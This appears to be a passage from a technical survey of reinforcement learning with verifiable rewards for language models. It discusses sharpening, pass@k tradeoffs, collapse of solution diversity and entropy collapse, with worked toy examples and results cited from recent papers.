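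At λ = 0.2, the trained policy put 97% of its probability on the sequences 000, 111 and 222. At λ = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. The filtered model would have given about 49% to the six valid sequences that don't just repeat one token. Collapse also occurred in a version of the toy model that could represent the filtered model exactly, because at small λ the steep early gains in success rate pulled the policy toward a single answer. Starting from the solution for a moderate λ greatly reduced the collapse, so the outcome depends on the path of training as well as its target.

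It is unclear how far this carries over to large language models. Dymetman presents the collapse as a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee, and a model that reads the whole text so far has no blind spot like the one in the toy example. Theorists have proved that standard language models cannot represent some filtered models, but this doesn't show that filtering for correct solutions to a typical mathematics problem produces one of them.

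### Sharpening without a verifier

Training can also concentrate probability when no outside check exists. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, study the case where the reward for a response is the logarithm of the probability that the base model itself gives it. Putting this reward into the tilt yields

q\*(y) ∝ base(y)^(1 + 1/λ)

so the ideal policy is the base model raised to a power. For the three answers with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, setting λ to 1 means squaring each probability and rescaling, which gives 0.82, 0.09 and 0.09. Success rises from 0.80 to 0.91. But the second correct answer shrinks exactly as much as the wrong one, because the base model considers them equally likely, and the ratio between the correct answers goes from three to one to nine to one. At the fourth power it is 81 to one. If the most likely answer had been the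 wrong one, squaring would have cut the success rate from 0.40 to 0.18.

This kind of sharpening therefore helps only where likely responses tend to be correct. Huang and colleagues tested this by drawing 50 responses to each problem and keeping the one the model rated most probable. The kept response beat a single random sample for every pairing of model and task. Its advantage over greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, was less consistent. The method failed where the model was weak and its probabilities carried little information. It also failed where the most likely responses were short ones that skipped the reasoning, as happened with GPT-3.5 on GSM8K.

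Fine-tuning on the selected responses can build the improvement into the model. Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, improved on its own greedy accuracy by a relative 19% on MATH but by less than 2% on GSM8K, using the best checkpoint for each.

A model can learn to prefer its most likely response only if it sometimes writes that response. Huang and colleagues express this requirement as a coverage coefficient, the average over problems of 1 / (base probability of the most likely response). This is different from coverage meaning the share of problems solved. If the base model writes its most likely response half the time on one problem and once in a thousand attempts on another, the coefficient for the two problems is (2 + 1,000) / 2 = 501.

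In the worst case, any method that only samples from the base model and checks its probabilities needs a number of samples roughly proportional to this coefficient. Reinforcement learning with an exploration bonus can avoid this requirement, but Huang and colleagues prove this only under extra assumptions about the model's structure, and their worked example is a class of models far simpler than neural networks.

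Real RLVR has a verifier, so its ideal result should not depend on likelihood in this way, yet some of its effects look similar. On the locked problems in Yang's tests, the trained model's most common wrong answer was also the base model's in about half the cases. Raising the base model's probabilities to a power would produce that pattern, but not the other half of the cases, where a different wrong answer became the most common.

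### How much of the gain does sharpening reproduce?

If RLVR mostly sharpens the base model, sampling from a sharpened base model should give similar accuracy without further training. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tried this with the base model's distribution raised to the fourth power, which they call the power distribution.

Sampling from the power distribution differs from lowering the temperature because it sharpens the distribution over whole answers rather than each next-token choice separately. Suppose one opening word leads to a single answer with probability 0.4, and another leads to three answers with probability 0.2 each. Ordinary sampling chooses the second opening 60% of the time. Squaring and renormalizing the two opening probabilities raises that to 69%. Doing the same to the probabilities of the four complete answers instead lowers it to 43%, because the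 first opening leads to the single most likely answer.

Computing the power distribution directly would require summing over every possible text, so Karan and Du approximate it. Their program writes an answer in blocks of 192 tokens. After each block, it picks a random earlier position, rewrites everything from there, and compares the base model's probabilities for the old and new versions. It usually keeps the likelier version and sometimes the other, with odds set so that repeated revision approaches the power distribution. With ten revisions per block, this generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

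The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B show the percentage of problems solved with one answer per problem, and include tests of programming (HumanEval) and graduate-level science (GPQA).

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Base model, low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Base model, power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO, trained on MATH | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

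On MATH500, power sampling recovers 87% of GRPO's gain without changing any parameters. But low temperature alone recovers 67%, so much of the apparent gain from training comes from how poorly ordinary sampling works for this base model. Power sampling's win over GRPO on HumanEval is weaker evidence, because the GRPO model was trained only on mathematics. Karan and Du also found that power sampling's pass@k on MATH500 stayed well above GRPO's for k greater than 1 and matched the base model's at large k. This suggests that sampling can achieve most of RLVR's first-try accuracy without RLVR's loss of variety.

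A later replication, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), was less favourable. It applied the same sampler to two Qwen3 base models and a Llama model, and compared it with sampling at a temperature of 0.6. On MATH500, the sampler added 2.4 to 3.5 points, or 18% to 27% of what RLVR added. On AIME, it brought no consistent gain. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 9.6% of the 2024 problems with power sampling, 10.0% with standard sampling and 23.1% after RLVR. The 8-billion-parameter model did worse with power sampling than with greedy decoding on both years' AIME problems.

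The sampler, rather than sharpening itself, may cause part of this failure. On AIME, the share of responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and more responses ended in repetition. *Power-SMC* (2026) introduces a different sampler for the same distribution. Its sampler matched or beat the revision method on 13 of 16 model-benchmark pairs and ran 7 to 40 times faster. However, those tests did not include competition problems as hard as AIME.

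Zhang and colleagues also compared power sampling with standard sampling on MATH500, with eight attempts per problem. The 4-billion-parameter model solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once with power sampling and 408 with standard sampling. It solved two problems only with power sampling and ten only with standard sampling. The differences are small, but the tradeoff is the same as in RLVR on a smaller scale, with the model becoming more reliable on problems it could already solve and solving slightly fewer of the rest.

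Sharpening by likelihood thus reproduces much of RLVR's gain on one older model and an easy benchmark, but little of it on newer models and hard problems. A verifier adds information that the base model's probabilities lack, and that information appears to matter more on hard problems.

### Strategies shared across problems

The ideal tilt treats every problem separately, but in training, an update that makes a method more probable on one problem usually makes it more probable on others too. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) models this effect and works out when it must have a downside.

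In Liu's model, a policy is a single set of weights over a fixed list of strategies. To answer any problem, it draws a strategy according to the weights, and that strategy solves the problem with a fixed probability. Training then changes the weights by a tilt:

new weight of strategy j ∝ old weight × exp(τ × average success of strategy j over all problems)

Here τ measures the amount of training. The formula is exact for an idealised update, and GRPO stayed very close to it in Liu's simulations. Unlike the earlier tilt, this formula uses rewards averaged over all problems, so a strategy that works on many problems gains weight on every problem, including those where it never works.

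Suppose strategy A always solves 80% of problems and never solves the rest, while strategy B solves only the other 20%. The base policy uses A with probability 0.6, and training raises this to 0.95.

| Attempts (k) | Base policy, pass@k | Trained policy, pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Pass@1 rises from 0.56 to 0.77 because most problems need A. But the success rate on problems that need B falls from 0.40 to 0.05 per attempt, so the base policy solves more problems when each gets three or more attempts. The trained policy still sometimes uses B, so the gap nearly closes by 64 attempts.

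Further training makes the tradeoff worse. Doubling τ raises A's weight to 0.996, which adds less than 3 points to pass@1 but lowers pass@16 by another 10, to 0.81. The later steps of Yue and colleagues' long GRPO run showed a similar pattern.

Liu calls the situation in this example exclusive specialisation, meaning that each strategy solves some problems that no other strategy solves. By the no-free-lunch theorem, any update that raises pass@1 in this situation lowers the success rate on at least one problem. The weights add up to 1, so raising one strategy's weight lowers another's, and no other strategy can make up the loss on the problems that only the strategy that lost weight solves. The theorem still holds if other strategies sometimes solve those problems, as long as they do so rarely enough.

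Liu also gives an exact condition for when moving weight between strategies cannot improve one problem without hurting another. It must be possible to assign each problem a positive number, which Liu calls a price, so that all strategies have the same total. A strategy's total is the sum, over all problems, of the problem's price times the strategy's chance of solving it. Moving weight between strategies then leaves the total unchanged, so any gain must be offset by a loss. In the example, the totals are equal when each of B's problems has four times the price of one of A's. If no such prices exist, some shift of weight helps at least one problem and hurts none.

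A model can shift probability away from the best strategy for a problem without lowering its success rate on any problem. In Liu's counterexample, two specialists each solve their own problem every time, the other specialist's problem 90% of the time and a third problem half the time. A generalist solves the specialists' problems 96% of the time and the third problem always, so each strategy is the best at one problem. Taking probability from the two specialists in the right proportion and giving it to the generalist leaves the success rate on one problem unchanged and raises it on the other two.

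In the extreme case, one strategy is at least as good as every other on every problem, so a policy can put all its weight on that strategy without lowering its success rate on any problem. The policy then uses only one strategy, but pass@k does not fall at any k.

### When the base model must overtake

A crossover requires a loss on the hardest problems, because these account for nearly all the remaining failures when k is large. Gains elsewhere can outweigh a loss on easier problems. Liu's extra condition ensures a loss on the hardest problems by requiring that every strategy that can solve the base policy's hardest problems has an average success rate below the base policy's pass@1. The tilt reduces the weight of all those strategies, so the lowest success rate in the test drops further, and the base policy must lead from some k onwards.

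The example meets this condition. The base policy has its lowest success rate on B's problems, at 0.40 per attempt, and B's average success rate is 0.20, well below the pass@1 of 0.56.

If the base policy instead used A only 20% of the time, A's problems would be the hardest, and training would strengthen the strategy that solves them. Raising A's weight to 0.5 would lower success on B's problems from 0.8 to 0.5, but the trained policy would still outperform the base policy at every k. A crossover would appear only if training continued until B's weight fell below 0.2, the base policy's success rate on its hardest problems. The same training process can therefore produce no crossover early on and a clear one later.

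Liu also proves that the two curves cross at most once if training keeps the problems in the same order of difficulty. Yang's data do not fit that assumption, so the curves could in principle cross more than once.

All of these losses depend on problems sharing a policy. Liu shows that if each problem had its own policy and training followed the exact gradient, success on a problem would never fall, so there would be no crossover. This agrees with the ideal tilt, which makes every solvable problem easier. Training on small groups of samples can still cause temporary drops in success.

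These results are theorems about a mathematical model, not measurements of language models, and they depend heavily on two assumptions. First, the list of strategies is fixed, so training can change how often the policy uses each strategy but cannot improve one or add a new one. Liu's claim that reinforcement "cannot widen the reasoning frontier" therefore rests partly on this assumption, which rules out the most obvious way to widen it. Second, the policy's weights on the strategies are the same for every problem. A language model's choice of strategy can depend on the problem, and if it learned to use strategy A on the problems A solves and B on the problems B solves, it would solve every problem on the first try. Real models probably fall between shared weights and a separate policy for each problem, with training on one problem affecting similar ones.

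Some evidence fits the shared-strategy model. ProRL's base model solved two AIME problems equally often, but after training it did far better on one and never solved the other. Tilting each problem's distribution separately would have raised both success rates. Shared strategies can raise one rate and lower the other if the two problems depend on different strategies. Confirming this would require identifying those strategies and showing that few other strategies solve the same problems.

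Liu's own comparison with data is limited. In published results for Qwen2.5-7B on Omni-MATH, the GRPO model scored 14.9 points higher than its base model at k = 1 and 0.8 points lower at k = 256. The theory predicts a single crossing when training preserves the order of difficulty, but a deficit of 0.8 points could easily be noise.

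## How do correct alternatives disappear in practice?

The ideal tilt keeps a problem's correct answers in their original proportions, but real training runs do not. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, built ModeBench, a set of tasks that each have several correct solutions, such as colouring a graph or writing a Python program. The verifier for each task identifies which solution an answer uses as well as whether it is correct, so a reworded answer doesn't count as a new one. Diversity is then the probability that two correct answers to the same problem use different solutions:

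diversity = 1 − Σ q(c)²

Here q(c) is the share of correct answers that use solution c. Two solutions with shares of 0.75 and 0.25 score 0.375, and a single solution scores 0. The formula leaves out wrong answers, so a model doesn't score higher just by being right more often.

d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with three RLVR algorithms on five kinds of task, with five runs of each combination. Average diversity fell in 14 of the 15 combinations. In the Python tasks, the model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way before training, and as few as 22 afterwards. The model is small and the tasks are built to have many solutions, so the size of the drop may not carry over to ordinary mathematics problems. Several mechanisms could cause it, and they can act at the same time.

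### Common answers pull ahead

The simplest model of a policy is a softmax, which gives each answer a number called a logit and makes the answer's probability proportional to the exponential of its logit. Ordinary policy-gradient training moves each logit in proportion to

probability of the answer × (its reward − the average reward)

Take the earlier problem with two correct answers, at 0.6 and 0.2, and a wrong one at 0.2. The average reward is 0.8.

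| | Correct answer 1 | Correct answer 2 | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Reward minus average | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.8 |
| Change in logit (step size 1) | +0.12 | +0.04 | −0.16 |
| Probability after | 0.641 | 0.197 | 0.162 |

Both correct answers receive the same reward, but the first answer's logit rises three times as much because that answer is three times as common. The second answer's logit also rises, but its probability falls slightly. The three logit changes add up to zero, which *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) identifies as a general property of these updates.

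The gap then feeds on itself. For GRPO, *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* derives the expected change in the logarithm of the ratio between two correct answers:

step size × advantage of a correct answer × group size × (p₁ − p₂)

The further ahead the first answer is, the faster its lead grows. This growth slows as failures become rare, because the advantage shrinks. If training follows the exact gradient in the example until the policy is right 99% of the time, the probabilities are about 0.90 and 0.09 for the two correct answers and 0.01 for the wrong one. The ratio between the correct answers rises from three to one to about ten to one, and reaches about 31 to one at 99.9% success.

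*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the same kind of feedback for whole strategies under GRPO and the related methods GSPO and DAPO. In that analysis, probability moves between strategies faster than between different wordings of one strategy. A model could therefore lose a strategy while the wording of its solutions still varies.

These calculations all describe idealised policies. A language model has no separate logit for each complete solution, so the formulas show which way training pushes a real model but can't predict how fast its range of solutions narrows.

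### Rare correct answers go unsampled

The softmax calculation averages over every answer the policy might give, but a real training step uses only a handful of samples. A correct answer with probability 0.01 is missing from a group of eight samples 92% of the time. When it is missing, a GRPO update to a softmax policy doesn't change its logit. Its probability can still change, because the logits of the sampled answers change and the probabilities have to add up to 1.

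Fan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse*, work out the policy that a single group of samples pushes toward:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(n × advantage / (β × G))

Here n is the number of times the answer appears in a group of G samples, and β is the strength of the KL penalty. For an unsampled answer, n is 0 and the exponential is 1, so only the rescaling changes its probability.

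Suppose a common correct answer has probability 0.60, a rare correct one 0.01 and a wrong one 0.39, and the group contains the common answer five times and the wrong one three times. With β = 1, the rare answer's probability falls from 0.0100 to 0.0082. If the common answer instead has probability 0.30 and the wrong one 0.69, and the group contains the common answer twice and the wrong one six times, the rare answer's probability rises to 0.0109. Unsampled correct answers lose probability mainly on problems the policy already tends to get right. Fan and colleagues prove that they always lose probability when each sampled correct answer is more probable than each sampled wrong one.

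They contrast this with the exponential tilt, an ideal with infinitely many samples in which every correct answer gains probability. Increasing the group size G reduces the role of chance but does not lead to that ideal. As G grows, n/G approaches the answer's own probability, so the exponent in their formula still favours common answers.

A rare correct answer can reappear in runs that return to the same problem many times. For such runs, the claim in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that an answer whose probability is far below one over the group size "cannot recover" is too strong. Twenty passes with eight samples each produce 160 samples per problem. If the rare answer's probability stayed at 0.01, it would appear at least once in about 80% of such runs, and at 0.001 in about 15%.

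But an unusual correct method may not gain much from being sampled. GRPO scores each answer against its group, so the method gets a large boost on a problem the model almost never solves, but very little on one it usually solves another way.

A rare answer can also regain probability late in training. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) describes a toy policy in which an initially likely option first gained probability and then lost it. The options earned different rewards, so one with a higher reward could eventually overtake it. When a verifier rewards all correct answers equally, there is no such reason for the trend to reverse.

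### Chance removes equally good strategies

Even two strategies with equal rewards and equal probabilities don't stay equally likely for long. A batch of 16 samples splits exactly eight to eight only about 20% of the time. The update then raises the probability of whichever strategy came up more often, so the next batch starts from uneven odds. If nothing moves the probabilities back toward each other, they change at random until one strategy has nearly all of the probability. Biologists call the same process genetic drift, in which a gene variant with no benefit can take over a small population by luck.

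Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, use the mathematics of drifting populations to compare training methods. One of them is STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), an early form of rejection-sampling fine-tuning. For two correct solutions a and b, their model gives these rates of change in log(p_a / p_b):

- STaR: (p_a − p_b) / (total probability of correct solutions)
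- GRPO: 0

STaR therefore increases any early lead one solution has over the other. GRPO does not favor either solution, so their ratio changes only because batches are sampled randomly.

They tested this in simulations without a language model. The policy was a list of 12 probabilities, one for each of eight correct solutions and four wrong ones. The correct solutions were grouped into three strategies. A run counted as collapsed once a single solution held at least 75% of the probability and a single strategy held at least 90%. In five runs of each method, STaR collapsed almost at once, while GRPO with batches of 16 took a median of about 4,700 steps. With batches of 64, GRPO had not collapsed when the simulation ended at step 5,000. In a drift model of this kind, the time to collapse grows in proportion to the batch size, so batches of 64 might need around 19,000 steps.

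GRPO is neutral here, while the more common correct answer pulled ahead in the softmax example, because the two calculations use different update rules. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar multiply each solution's probability by a factor that depends only on its score, so the ratio between two correct solutions stays the same. The softmax gradient changes each logit by an amount that also depends on how common the answer is. Neither rule describes a language model exactly, because a real update changes weights that all answers share.

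The size of the drift is also uncertain. The random term in the equations keeps acting after the policy has stopped making mistakes. But in real GRPO, a group of eight correct answers contributes nothing to the update, so direct drift on a problem should stop once the model always solves it. The fast collapse of STaR also depends on the update rule. When every answer is correct, a softmax policy that imitates its own samples does not change on average, so any drift comes from random sampling.

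In two other toy experiments, models trained with ordinary softmax updates still collapsed. In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, a policy started with equal probability on each correct output, and GRPO concentrated the probability on an arbitrary one. Fan and colleagues trained a small classifier on a description of a Persian cat and rewarded both "Cat" and "Persian" as labels. In every setting, nearly all the probability ended up on one of the two labels, and luck in early sampling determined which. Larger groups delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. Collapse was fastest with raw rewards and slowest with rewards normalised within the group, as in GRPO. AdamW, a common optimiser for language models, generally sped up the collapse because it carries past updates forward, which amplifies early luck.

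### Shared weights spread a preference

In the mechanisms so far, each problem could have its own policy. In Liu's model, all problems shared the same weights on the same strategies. Fan and colleagues analyse an intermediate case, in which training on one problem changes the answers to another by an amount that depends on how similar the two problems are.

They compare two correct answers to the second problem. One appeared in the training samples for the first problem and the other did not. Under simplifying assumptions about how updates spread, the ratio between the smallest gain of the sampled answer and the largest gain of the unsampled one is

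R = s × (λ/ρ + G − 1) − 1

Here s is the share of the update that goes to the sampled answer, λ measures how strongly an update on an answer affects that answer, ρ measures how strongly it affects other answers, and G is the group size. With half the update on one answer, λ/ρ = 5 and eight samples, R is 5, so the sampled answer gains at least five times as much on a problem not used in the update. With only an eighth of the update on that answer, R drops to 0.5 and the formula no longer guarantees it a larger gain. A preference therefore spreads most strongly when training has already narrowed the answers to the first problem.

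In the cat classifier, Fan and colleagues trained only on the Persian and tracked how often the model labelled a Siamese cat "Siamese". That share fell during training, and it fell faster when the two descriptions were more alike. Larger groups also sped up the decline, although they had slowed the collapse on the Persian itself.

This experiment also shows how lost variety on one problem can become an error on another. The label "Persian" is correct for the animal in training but wrong for the Siamese. Something similar might explain some of the locked problems in Yang's tests, where trained models settled on a wrong answer to problems the base model could solve. Testing this would require tracing the wrong answer back to training problems on which the same approach works, which can't be done with a four-label classifier.

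Coupling between problems can also be harmful without a verifier. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) models training in which the reward comes from the model's own outputs. In its setup, each problem's logits are the sum of a part specific to that problem and a shared part that favours some answers over others, so the model's answers to many problems can shift together toward the same answer.

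### Training continues on solved problems

A run usually continues after first-try accuracy has stopped improving. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied this overtraining in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH training problems for 20 epochs (passes through the data), with eight samples per problem. The share of the training spent on problems the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts grew from 16.0% to 64.3%.

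The table shows average scores on two harder benchmarks, Minerva and OlympiadBench.

| | Base model | Epoch 5 | Epoch 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 (%) | 26.5 | 37.3 | 37.7 |
| pass@256 (%) | 79.7 | 75.2 | 70.6 |

Over the last 15 epochs, pass@1 rose by 0.4 points and pass@256 fell by 4.6. Meanwhile, success on the training problems rose from 69% to 77% while pass@1 on MATH500 stayed at about 72%, so the model was improving only on problems it had trained on. But pass@256 had already dropped by 4.5 points at epoch 5, when pass@1 was still rising quickly, so late training accounts for about half of the loss.

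For the rest, Chen and colleagues point to wasted updates on problems the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its success rate is probably near 1/8, so its pass@256 on that problem is already almost exactly 1. More training on the problem can hardly raise pass@256 but can still concentrate probability. They conclude that pass@256 has real room to improve only on problems with no success in eight attempts. This is slightly overstated, because a problem with a success rate of 0.005 still produces a success in about 4% of groups of eight attempts, and its pass@256 is only 0.72.

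To test this explanation, researchers trained further models only on problems with a chosen number of successes out of eight attempts. Training only on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model on difficult benchmarks, while training on problems with more successes tended to produce larger drops in pass@256. This is the most direct evidence that training on solved problems does harm, but the runs also differ in which answers they reinforce. When all eight attempts fail, the update only lowers the probability of wrong answers, and when all eight succeed, it only raises the probability of correct ones. The drops might therefore come from rewarding successes at all, regardless of how well the model already solves the problem.

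The algorithm also matters here. The 20-epoch run rewarded correct answers with +1 and wrong ones with −1 without subtracting the group average, so a group of eight correct answers still reinforced whichever solutions happened to come up, and the model could drift on problems it had already solved. GRPO gives such groups no weight, yet it still ended 3.2 points below the base model at k = 256 on MATH500, compared with 4.2 points below for the 20-epoch run. All these results come from one training set and models of about 7 billion parameters.

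### Which solution format wins?

Researchers can rarely tell where a model's alternatives came from, because developers seldom publish their pretraining data. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided this problem by pretraining their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on open mathematical text and three collections of solved problems. Each collection has a recognisable format:

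- TinyGSM contains solutions written as short Python programs.
- OpenMathInstruct1 also contains code, in a different style.
- OpenMathInstruct2 contains solutions in ordinary language.

After pretraining on all three formats, the models could answer a question in any of them. Zhao and colleagues then trained them on GSM8K problems with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm than GRPO. They rewarded only correct final answers, so the reward did not favour any format.

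The 150-million-parameter model still switched almost entirely to TinyGSM-style code within the first epoch, and its accuracy rose fastest during that epoch. Majority-vote accuracy over 64 answers improved by about 5 points, while pass@64 fell slightly toward the end. With a KL penalty ten times as strong, the model kept some ordinary-language solutions, and it had similar pass@1 and no drop in pass@64. GRPO also converged on one format, though less stably.

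The small models did not always end up with the format that was most common at the start. In one mixture, the small model started with 62% of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the TinyGSM style, but ended up writing TinyGSM-style code. In most runs, the small models settled on the format that had been most accurate before reinforcement learning. This is consistent with the softmax calculation, which favours the more common of two equally good answers, because the formats differed in quality.

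The more accurate solution format does not always become dominant. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in the pretraining data, the model began with a similar mix of formats, and TinyGSM-style solutions were still more accurate. Even though training selected for success, OpenMathInstruct1-style solutions displaced them. The model finished with lower accuracy than in the first case, and its performance got worse near the end of training.

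Which format takes over also depends on model size. With the same three collections, the 1-billion-parameter model moved to ordinary language, which had initially been its rarest format and less accurate than TinyGSM. It still ended up more accurate than the small model. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a larger model is better able to reason correctly in ordinary language, while a small one depends on the simpler structure of code. If so, the outcome depends on how much a format can improve during training, which can't be determined from its initial share or accuracy. Theories that assume a fixed list of strategies with fixed success rates leave out this improvement.

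Outputs also became less varied within the dominant format. Zhao and colleagues pretrained another small model on TinyGSM alone, so it learned only that format. At first it mixed single and double quotation marks around the comments in its programs, both of which Python accepts. By the end of reinforcement learning, it had converged on one.

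## What is entropy collapse, and what drives it?

The small model that settled on one kind of quotation mark had become nearly certain of that token. In entropy collapse, a model becomes nearly certain of almost every token in its answers. Training often stops improving the model around the same time, but entropy collapse is not the same as a loss of strategies.

### A typical run

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming problems. In each round, a model wrote eight answers to each of 512 problems, and the researchers dropped the problems where the answers were all right or all wrong. By default, they used no KL penalty.

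Token entropy dropped sharply at the start of every run and kept falling toward zero, while accuracy on test problems rose quickly and then flattened. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 updates accounted for 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain, and the first 800 accounted for more than 90% of each.

A policy that is certain of every token gives identical answers to a prompt, which all get the same reward, so it learns nothing more from GRPO. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a more general result from earlier work, that the size of the policy gradient is at most twice the entropy. Learning must therefore slow down as entropy approaches zero, even if the policy is still poor. But accuracy also flattens when a model has learned most of what it can from the training problems, so a plateau that coincides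 with low entropy isn't necessarily caused by it.

### A formula for the reward still available

Cui and colleagues found that one curve fits the relationship between entropy and accuracy throughout a run:

R = −a × exp(H) + b

Here R is accuracy on the test problems, H is token entropy, and a and b are constants fitted for each model and training set. When H reaches zero, R equals b − a, which is the predicted ceiling. Subtracting the current accuracy from the ceiling gives

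reward still available = a × (exp(H) − 1)

Suppose a model starts with an accuracy of 20% and an entropy of 0.25, and a = 1. The formula predicts that accuracy can rise by 28.4 points, to a ceiling of 48.4%. The predicted remaining gain shrinks to 5.1 points once entropy has fallen to 0.05, and to one point at 0.01.

Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to only the first 36 training steps of Qwen2.5 models and predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with an average error of 0.9 points in mathematics and 1.2 in code. Three reinforcement learning algorithms produced the same curve for a 7-billion-parameter model, and the curve's two constants changed smoothly with model size.

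However, the formula describes runs without intervention to keep entropy up. In a later experiment, Cui and colleagues applied a KL penalty to at most 0.2% of tokens, the ones that contributed most to the fall in entropy. Entropy stayed more than ten times higher than under plain GRPO, and average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 38.6% to 40.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8% to 52.2% for a 32-billion-parameter one. With fixed constants, the formula would have predicted lower accuracy at higher entropy, so the ceiling depends on how developers train the model. Cui and colleagues caution that the formula may not be universal, since researchers who used other models or trained on another policy's answers saw different entropy patterns.

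### Why entropy usually falls, and when it rises first

The direction of the change follows from the softmax formula, applied here to single tokens, each with a logit z and a probability p. The derivation, for one point in a text, takes four steps:

1. Differentiating the entropy H with respect to one token's logit gives −p × (log p + H).
2. If an update changes every logit by a small amount Δz, the entropy changes by about −Σ p × (log p + H) × Δz, summed over all tokens.
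3. The average of log p under the policy is −H, so log p + H measures how far a token's log-probability is above average. The sum is therefore a covariance, and ΔH ≈ −Cov(log p, Δz).
4. An ordinary policy-gradient update changes each logit by the step size η times the token's probability times its advantage A, which gives

ΔH ≈ −η × Cov(log p, p × A)

Entropy falls when tokens that are already likely under the model tend to have a high advantage, and rises when the advantage is concentrated on unlikely tokens. The next table shows both cases for a choice between three tokens, with a step size of 1 and a reward of 1 for the correct token.

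| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Change in logit if token 1 is right | +0.21 | −0.14 | −0.07 |
| Change in logit if token 3 is right | −0.07 | −0.02 | +0.09 |

The entropy before the update is 0.80. One update lowers it by about 0.10 if token 1 is right, but raises it by about 0.03 if token 3 is right, because probability then moves from the most likely token to a rare one. The rise is temporary, and the entropy is below 0.4 by the time token 3 has a probability of 0.9. Entropy can therefore rise early in a run if the base model's most likely choices are wrong for the task, then fall as the new choices become more likely.

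Chen and colleagues show in their analysis of flexible entropy control that punishing a token has the opposite effect on entropy from rewarding it. Lowering the probability of a likely token spreads probability over the others, while lowering that of an unlikely token concentrates it further. The effect reverses roughly where −log p equals the entropy. They tested rewarded and punished tokens separately at high and low probabilities, and entropy moved in the predicted direction in all four cases.

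For most base models on most training problems, the likely answers are more often right, so the covariance is positive. Cui and colleagues measured it during a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B, treating each whole answer as a single choice. The covariance started large and shrank during training but stayed positive throughout, and it was higher on easy problems than on hard ones. The measured curves for the covariance and the entropy change only followed a similar course, although Cui and colleagues write in the abstract that the two "matched exactly". A closer match would be surprising, because the derivation applies to a model in which the logit for each token in each context can change independently, whereas a language model's logits depend on shared weights.

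The overall decline in entropy can also be the small net result of much larger effects that mostly cancel. At the first training step, the average covariance per token was 0.003, but the top half of tokens averaged 0.152, so the bottom half averaged about −0.146. The top 0.02% averaged 5.65. This explains how a penalty on so few tokens could change how entropy evolves over a whole run.

As entropy collapses, the model's confidence may become a less reliable guide to its accuracy. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models from runs with more severe collapse were less well calibrated.

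Entropy can fall even when the covariance is zero on average. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that repeatedly trains on its own samples, all with the same reward. Its probabilities drift at random, like those of the equally good strategies in the toy simulations. If a model chooses between two answers with equal probability, its entropy is 0.693. A random step to 60–40 in either direction lowers it to 0.673, so average entropy falls even though the reward favours neither answer.

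Huang and colleagues then reversed the sign and penalized every sample. By the usual explanation, entropy should rise, because likely answers are now penalized most often. Their theory predicts that entropy falls on average, and it did fall in the experiment. The proof assumes that entropy is concave along each update, so that a random step in either direction lowers it on average, but this may not hold for a real network. In their reinforcement learning runs, methods that make updates less random, such as scoring each answer against its group, also slowed the loss of entropy.

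### Clipping and reused samples

The same reward can produce different entropy curves depending on how a developer implements the update. GRPO usually makes several updates with each batch of answers, and it typically clips at 0.8 and 1.2 times the probability a token had when the model wrote the answers. For a token with a probability of 0.01, the upper limit is 0.012, while for a token at 0.9 it is 1.08, which no probability can reach. The upper limit therefore restrains rewarded tokens only if they are not already very likely, and this includes the unlikely tokens that would raise entropy if they were rewarded.

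The lower clipping limit mostly preserves entropy. Xu and colleagues calculated how the updates blocked by clipping would have changed entropy, and found that those blocked at the lower limit would mostly have reduced it, while those blocked at the upper limit would mostly have raised it. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* reaches the same conclusion and recommends a tighter lower limit to prevent collapse.

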